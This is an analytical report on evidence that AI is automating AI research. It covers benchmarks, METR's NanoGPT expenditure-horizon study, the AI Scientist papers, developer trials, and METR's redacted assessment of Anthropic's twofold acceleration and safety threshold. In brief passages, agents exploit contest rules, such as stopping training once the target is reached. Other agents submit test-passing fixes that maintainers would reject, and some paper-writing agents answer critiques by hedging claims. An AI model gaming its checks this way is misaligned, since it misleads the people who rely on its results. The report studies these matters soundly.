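METR published RE-Bench in November 2024, when no other highly realistic test compared AI agents directly with people on AI research. It has seven open-ended engineering problems, which 61 experts tried in 71 attempts of eight hours each. The experts made some progress in 82% of attempts and matched or beat METR's own strong solutions in 24%. The agents did better than people when both had little time or money, but people did better with larger budgets. Eight hours is a short time for research, and each problem comes with a score to improve, so the experts did not have to choose a goal themselves.

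METR later included RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon tests, and by February 2026 the best models had nearly saturated those tests. Scores on similar benchmarks have also risen quickly. In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Clark reports that the best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

Anthropic tests its models by having them speed up a program that trains a small language model. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025, Opus 4.5 reached 16.5-fold in November, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. The human comparison only covers a fourfold speed-up, so the test doesn't show how long a person would need to match Mythos Preview. The starting program also has a lot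 of room for improvement, unlike the code that AI companies have spent years optimising.

PostTrainBench is harder because the agent has to improve a model. The agent starts with a small language model that has had only its initial training, and has a fixed time to raise that model's score on a benchmark, such as a set of mathematics or programming questions. In April 2026, the models trained by the best agents, which ran on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 25% to 28% on average. The versions of the same small models that their developers had post-trained for public release averaged 51%.

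This comparison is unfair in both directions. Professional teams could spend far longer on their models than the agents could, but they were trying to make a generally useful assistant, while the agents could concentrate on one benchmark. An agent that reached 51% would show that it can train a small model to do well on a test, which is easier than making a good product.

### The price of a one per cent improvement

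Agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so the budget at which the two perform equally well is a measure of the agents' ability. METR (2026) calls this budget the expenditure horizon and estimates it using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

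METR first estimated how much human work an improvement takes. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that made training 9.8% faster in total, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised those estimates because the model tended to underestimate how long people spent experimenting. This gave about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

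METR then gave agents up to $10,000 and five days to improve on the 78th record, which was 85.56 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their solutions. Those agents had mistaken random variation in training times for improvement. Four newer models made real gains and had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best and made training about 1.5% faster.

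At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of work, or about three working days. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of labour into the contest. Agents working alone have therefore contributed very little by comparison, though people may have worked faster with AI's help.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made, and would have accepted about 70% of them. Those changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which GPT-5.5 found by examining how long each step took. But much of the work was "mostly fiddling with knobs", and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution. Some changes exploited the contest's rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model being trained reached the required standard.

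The expenditure horizon is very sensitive to the estimate of human costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's estimate of human costs is probably too low. One contributor spent around 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR didn't count towards any particular record. The estimate also leaves out the work behind published research that inspired some of the records. A higher human cost would make the agents look better. But the agents' developers may have trained them on this contest, in which case they would do worse on an unfamiliar problem.

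The agents used their budgets inefficiently, spending 70% to 90% of the money on experiments. Cheaper experiments would probably not help much, because the agents made most of their progress early and then nearly stopped improving.

The contest also offers some evidence on whether ideas get harder to find. While training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the human work behind each 1% improvement stayed about the same. In Jones's equation, that would put β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, close to zero instead of near 1. Fully automated research would then accelerate sharply. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the number of hours worked is too uncertain to support much confidence even within this range.

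### Picking the easy improvements first

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn their comparison with apple-picking into a formula that explains why agents start quickly and then stall. People can eventually find every possible improvement, but AI can find only a share q of them. The share still undiscovered is

e^(−P) × (1 − q + q × e^(−M))

where P and M are the amounts of human and machine effort, scaled by how quickly each finds improvements. More human effort can bring the total as close to zero as anyone likes. More machine effort can only bring the part in brackets down to 1 − q.

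Suppose there are 1,000 possible improvements and AI can find 300 of them. An agent runs for a week and finds 259, which would have taken a human team three months. In a second week, the agent finds only 35 more, whereas a human team that had found the first 259 itself would find another 192 in its next three months. The agent's second week is therefore equivalent to only about two weeks of human work.

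People, by contrast, find the same proportion of the remaining improvements in each month of work, whether or not AI has already found the easy ones. A new AI model therefore brings a sudden gain, and then progress returns to its old percentage rate until a better model arrives. The usual growth models instead predict that better AI will permanently raise the rate of progress. In practice, the gains might look smooth because companies release AI models so often.

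Results up to early 2026 fit this pattern. METR (2026) counted four recent NanoGPT records credited to AI agents by April. One cut training time by about 1.2% by replacing loops with faster library code, and another cut it by about 0.9% by combining two operations on the chip. By contrast, Muon, a training algorithm that people invented for the contest, cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in much larger models. In March the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on a training program for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that worked, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy hadn't found these changes by hand, but he didn't consider them novel research.

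Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a better way to schedule computing jobs that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. A company could make a lot of money from small gains like this without setting off an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth a week of professional work, though elsewhere in the same note they say a month. METR's result of about three days is lower than either, even though METR used newer AI models. This may be because the agents started from code that already included improvements found by AI. The model predicts a lower result in that case. A short expenditure horizon is therefore hard to interpret, because the agent might be weak or another agent might already have found the easy improvements.

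The basic model leaves out two helpful effects. AI can help people find difficult improvements, and a difficult improvement can make new easy ones possible, because any new training method has settings to tune.

### Predicting results and writing papers

Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. If one in twenty of an AI's ideas works, discarding half of the bad ones and none of the good ones would raise the success rate to almost one in ten. But testing these predictions requires ideas whose results are already known, so it doesn't measure whether AI can think of good ideas. A forecaster trained on past research may also be least reliable on ideas unlike anything people have tried.

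Anthropic's automated safety researchers, which are Claude agents, outperformed two people at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents came up with ideas as well as testing them. This is the best experimental evidence that AI can do some of the scientific work. But an agent that gets a reliable score for each guess can do well even if many of its guesses are poor.

A research paper has no such score, so some developers have used peer review instead. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that featured in Nature in March 2026, comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In its best-known test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers didn't know who had written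 them. One paper scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference, and they usually accept preliminary work and a larger share of submissions. Acceptance at a workshop doesn't show that the system could publish at the main conference. One success in three attempts is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system whose papers were accepted only one time in ten would still have at least one success in three attempts 27% of the time. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at a main conference, ACL 2025, though people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

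Peer review is an unreliable test even for human work. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers independently. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Since AI can generate papers cheaply, a developer could also submit many and announce only the ones that were accepted.

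### A test with unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended research using the main questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent worked on each question, and the researchers who wrote the paper, having spent months on the same question, reviewed what it produced. The test therefore didn't rely on a simple score or anonymous reviewers.

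Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault by themselves. Nine of the eleven colleagues of the researchers who answered a question about technical failure had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

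But the papers were poor. The authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and abandoned them too soon. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data and concluded from their failure that no method using the model's internal workings would help, which a reviewer called a "huge leap".

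Both agents also used less than half of their budget for running the model. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the research. Their papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection by itself.

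Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But bias is unlikely to explain failures this clear, and a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software had nearly all the same problems. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of them.

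More recent evidence suggests that judgement is still a weakness. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

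*Into the Unknown* (2026) offers a cheaper way to run such tests on more problems. It sets 15 open scientific problems, each with a published paper and that paper's code and data. A scientist sets the conditions for success, and a separate checklist covers misconduct that would make a result worthless. An AI judge marks the results, which makes the test easy to repeat with new models, but the AI judge in the freelance tests was far too lenient.

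### Developers working with AI

An AI that can't do research alone might still make researchers faster. The best way to find out is to choose at random which tasks people can use AI for. METR did this in 2025 with experienced open-source developers. AI slowed them down, although they believed it had sped them up. The summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* puts the slowdown at 19%.

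That result applies to the models of early 2025 and to people who already knew their projects well. Its more lasting lesson is that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a good reason to be cautious about surveys of AI companies' staff.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models did speed developers up materially, but the trial could no longer measure by how much, partly because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to accelerate. If a developer has ten five-hour tasks and AI would halve the time for four of them but not speed up the rest, AI would cut the total from 50 hours to 40. But if the developer doesn't want to risk having to do those four without AI and submits only the other six, the trial finds no benefit.

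Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three tasks would take 90 minutes each by hand, and three agents finish them all in two hours, each task appears to take longer with AI, even though the developer has saved two and a half hours overall. A trial could avoid this problem by measuring everything a person finishes in a month, but it would need many more people because that amount varies so much.

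SWE-bench tests whether AI can fix real faults in software, and checks the fixes with automatic tests. Clark reports that the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Claude Mythos Preview. But METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would not accept many of the fixes that pass. A fix can pass the tests and still make the program harder to maintain, for instance. If a maintainer has to rewrite it, much of the time AI saved is lost.

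### From single tasks to a research programme

Controlled tasks can show that a particular skill is no longer the obstacle. In the test with unpublished papers, for example, better engineering would hardly have helped, because the agents could already run whatever experiments they chose, but they chose the wrong ones. The head of a research programme makes many more choices of this kind, such as which team gets the chips, when to stop a project that has already taken six months, and whether a small result justifies an expensive training run.

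Nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI research depends on these choices. Clark thinks most progress comes from making systems bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which needs very little inspiration. On this view, AI that is excellent at engineering but fairly uncreative could still keep improving itself, though more slowly than AI with new ideas. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development is open-ended research and how much is improving known scores. If it is mostly improving known scores, their agents' failures matter much less for automating AI research than they would for automating other sciences.

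Judgement might also be trainable, because an AI reviewer that could recognise good research would provide the feedback that open-ended work lacks. The AI reviewers in the experiment consistently rejected the agents' two papers, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A simple next step would be to mix the agents' papers with strong unpublished papers by people and see whether the AI reviewers could tell them apart.

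Testing a whole research programme directly would take much longer. Researchers would have to give people and AI systems the same broad goal, the same chips and perhaps a year, and then check whether their discoveries worked in large models. By the end, the AI systems would be badly out of date. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will grow almost sevenfold in a year.

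## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies already run something like that year-long test, because their staff use each new model to help build the next. The results reach the public as four different measures, which news reports often confuse. The first is the percentage of code that AI writes. The second, personal uplift, is how many times more productive an employee is with AI than without it. The third, the speed-up of the organisation, is how many times faster the company finds better algorithms. The fourth, acceleration of capabilities, is how many times faster the company's models improve than they used to.

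AI can write nearly all of a company's code and still barely speed up progress in AI capabilities. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the researcher must still instruct it and check its work, so the coding takes five hours. The same 40 hours of work now takes 25, so the researcher's personal uplift is 40 ÷ 25, or 1.6.

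The company also needs chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, combines the two inputs with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If everyone at the company has an uplift of 1.6 and research compute follows its old trend, algorithms improve 1.6^0.55, or about 1.3, times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute. If better algorithms and growing training compute used to contribute equally, and only algorithmic progress speeds up, capabilities improve (1.3 + 1) ÷ 2, or 1.15, times as fast.

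At a second company, AI also writes 90% of the code, but it helps so much with everything else that work that would otherwise take 40 hours takes four. The same formulas give a very different result for this company.

| Measure | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 90% | 90% |
| Personal uplift | 1.6 | 10 |
| Speed-up of the organisation | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Acceleration of capabilities | 1.15 | 2.3 |

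### The companies' own figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved for its own use. In the second quarter of that year, the company's typical engineer added about eight times as much finished code to the shared codebase per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to inflate the count. But AI may still use more lines than a person would to do the same thing.

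The amount of research that Claude finishes without close supervision is more informative. By Anthropic's count, which Rodriguez discusses in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the share of research work Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The rise within five months is more striking than the level. If people no longer had to spend any time on 26% of the work, and the rest went no faster, they would be about 1.35 times as productive.

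The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding AI rose a hundredfold over the six months to July 2026. This is a measure of an input to research. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. A rise from 0.05% to 5% would be hundredfold, as would a rise from 0.5% to 50%, but only the second would mean that half the company's research compute was running coding AI.

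In May 2025, Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel used to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini was helping to train its own successors. But the two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding up that kernel could not have saved more than about 5%.

| Figure | Date | What outsiders can't check |
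|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI writes over 80% of approved code | May 2026 | How much of the code matters to research |
| Anthropic: eight times as much code per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 | How much of the extra code is useful |
| Anthropic: 26% of research work with only high-level supervision | August 2026 | How the company divides up and weights the work |
| OpenAI: hundredfold rise in the share of research compute for coding AI | July 2026 | The starting share, and what the company gained |
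| Google: 1% less training time | May 2025 | The timings, and how many other attempts failed |

All three companies sell coding AI, so they benefit if customers believe that it transformed the companies' own work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated how much personal uplift the eightfold figure implies, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps only with that work. In the simplest economic model, their uplift is then the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

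The answer barely depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend the time they save on that other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of the week coding, so much of the extra code comes from more hours of coding and AI needn't have sped it up as much. The table shows the results for three elasticities of substitution, where a higher number means that code is a better substitute.

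| Elasticity | Speed of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Personal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times as fast | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times as fast | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times as fast | 83% | 2.9 |

Kwa considers an elasticity below 0.5 implausible, because it would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast. If Anthropic published how its researchers divide their week, outsiders could tell which row is closest.

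The model's weakest assumption is that each new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, the ten who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold figure by 1.8, near the middle of that range, leaves 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that, after adjusting for length, about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

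Wordier code probably can't explain most of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. Newer models would have had to become much wordier very quickly to account for that growth. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, not counting any help AI gives with other work.

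In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of 3.5. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the speedup from AI in its overall rate of progress was well short of a sustained doubling. Kwa's estimate is compatible with that statement because the two refer to different measures.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

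METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest thing to an outside measurement of the acceleration of capabilities at an AI company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic refused a few of their requests for data and, before METR had reached a conclusion, dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

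KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments. However, AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

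The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, so public launches alone would not have shown the newest part of the trend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the useful date for such models is when most employees could first use them.

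The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, so the number of points a model gains for solving harder problems depends on how much harder those problems are assumed to be.

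METR's overall estimate also draws on evidence that the public can't see. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can score.

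METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more and more compute throughout, but steady growth would only have kept scores rising at their old rate. METR had access to figures for the training compute in each area of Anthropic's work, but the public can't check them.

People still direct the research. METR found that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" in some of those parts. Brinsa reports that, according to one researcher, coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, researchers now test far more ideas.

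### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

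Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they would apply even if the hidden evidence were weak. Letting a second independent group examine the full report would show whether others draw the same conclusions from it, without revealing the details to competitors.

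### The twelvefold self-reports

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

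METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji, and METR's own trial with developers had already shown how unreliable such impressions can be. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. An employee who uses AI to build a chart tool in one day instead of 12 might truthfully report a twelvefold gain. But if the tool is only worth an afternoon's work, the company gains much less.

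Still, a twelvefold personal uplift wouldn't contradict a twofold acceleration of capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the twofold figure. If growth in training compute hasn't changed, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers and experimental compute matter equally, the labour behind that improvement must have risen by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, sustaining it for months takes even more labour. Cotra estimates the necessary uplift at very roughly tenfold.

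Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The calculation assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration, so its rough agreement with the polls is weak evidence that AI caused it. Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold would also require a twelvefold uplift over 16 index points, but Anthropic's newest internal models are further ahead than the models in that test, so the threshold for them would be higher.

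### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled with AI's help, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before if it didn't have that help. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own researchers disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

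Most of METR's reasoning on this point is redacted. One public argument is that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Another is that other causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, could have started the acceleration but wouldn't easily have kept it going for a year. METR thinks such causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

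Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half after accounting for research compute, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if research compute stays on its old trend. If research compute grows in step with labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough.

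This argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders don't know how much research compute the company actually added. One could also say that AI caused the extra spending, since the chips would have been less useful without it, but an acceleration that needs ever more chips isn't self-sustaining, however much of the work AI does. Tadepalli thinks this strengthens the case for regulating AI by restricting research compute.

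METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Several forecasters came to expect advanced AI sooner because of the twofold estimate and the lack of an obvious obstacle.

### Other explanations for the faster rise

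One objection is that the Mythos models came from a much larger training run than earlier ones, which can bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose a company's score rises 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another ten. A line through the scores before and after that model would look much steeper, even if progress then returned to 15 points a year. Rodriguez reports Toby Ord's estimate that, after allowing for such a jump, Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

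METR answers that the newer unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, because their scores continued to rise quickly. But both could have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rise 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that METR relied mainly on evidence other than these scores. That is a fair reply to the charge that METR misread its graph, but it doesn't help readers who can't see the other evidence.

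The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress that doesn't require AI to have done any research. In 2024, OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in many steps. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speedup, and they wouldn't be the cause of Anthropic's either if it simply made the same improvement a year later.

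This explanation also weakens METR's argument from persistence. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate long after the change in 2024, so a new training method can apparently speed up progress for a long time. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger. It still judges that AI has become the main cause since late 2025, but the evidence that would best separate the two explanations is presumably in the redacted sections.

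METR found an acceleration of only 1.4-fold when it included models from all developers, which gives some support to the idea that Anthropic was catching up. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that competitors may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it, according to Rodriguez. Public data can help show that Anthropic sped up, but they can't separate AI's contribution from that of hiring or research compute.

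The index also mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and many of its benchmarks are nearly saturated. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration across several measures since the first reasoning models, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. On the other hand, Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores have not accelerated much even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. METR therefore thinks the index may sometimes understate how quickly AI is becoming more useful.

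### Anthropic's threshold and its risk reports

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company reaches it if it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

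These plans cost money and could slow the company down, so Anthropic has an incentive to stay just below the threshold. It also has an incentive to impress investors with fast progress. Its risk reports, which assess the danger its models pose, are therefore more useful when someone with neither incentive reviews them.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report and accepted its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. METR's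 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

By August the estimates in dispute were much closer together. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low. The private version also said it was plausible that the company's overall speedup had exceeded two. METR used one of the private version's leading indicators to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

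In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its main assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered was low, but thought that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "about two" would have been much more informative than "less than two".

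In early November, Anthropic warned in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, but outsiders can't check the forecasts or the internal models behind them. According to Rodriguez, the filing didn't specify what Anthropic would do as a result, only that it was evaluating the implications.

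## Surveys, interviews and forecasts

Anthropic relied partly on a forecast when it declared that it had met its threshold, and much of the public argument about AGI also depends on forecasts. People who have seen the same evidence give dates decades apart, some because they disagree about AI and others because they are answering different questions.

### Tasks in 2047, occupations in 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace's team. Some questions asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others asked the same about every occupation.

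| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the dates in the second row should be no later than those in the first. An occupation also requires somebody to decide what to do next and fit the pieces together, but those are tasks too.

Nobody has established why the answers differ so much. The order of the questions may have played a part. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date. Respondents may also have associated "task" with something short that has a clear result, and "occupation" with a whole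 working life. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found a similar gap before the 2023 results. The 352 researchers it surveyed gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within 122 years, much later than their estimate for the automation of every task.

This is more of a problem for forecasts than for labour-based definitions. "Every task" and "all occupations" set almost the same standard, but respondents evidently pictured different things. The claim that "experts expect AGI in 2047" therefore reflects their answers to only one wording of the question.

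Forecast dates also depend on the share of tasks that AI must be able to do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of paid human tasks in ten years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. Going from 90% to 99% would therefore take as long as reaching 90%, and a definition of AGI that requires "most" tasks could be met decades before one that requires nearly all. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others, so the results also depend on which experts are surveyed.

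According to AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022. In the 2023 survey it was 13 years earlier than in 2022, and the date for automating all occupations was 48 years earlier. The date for automating the job of AI researcher moved 25 years earlier. Respondents in 2023 also gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by 2028. Agents were doing that by April 2026, though not as well as professional teams. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, so its figures remain in use even though the models its respondents knew are obsolete.

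### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews give a better idea of the reasoning behind a forecast date. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and found some of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. People who don't take the subject seriously were probably less likely to agree to an hour-long interview.

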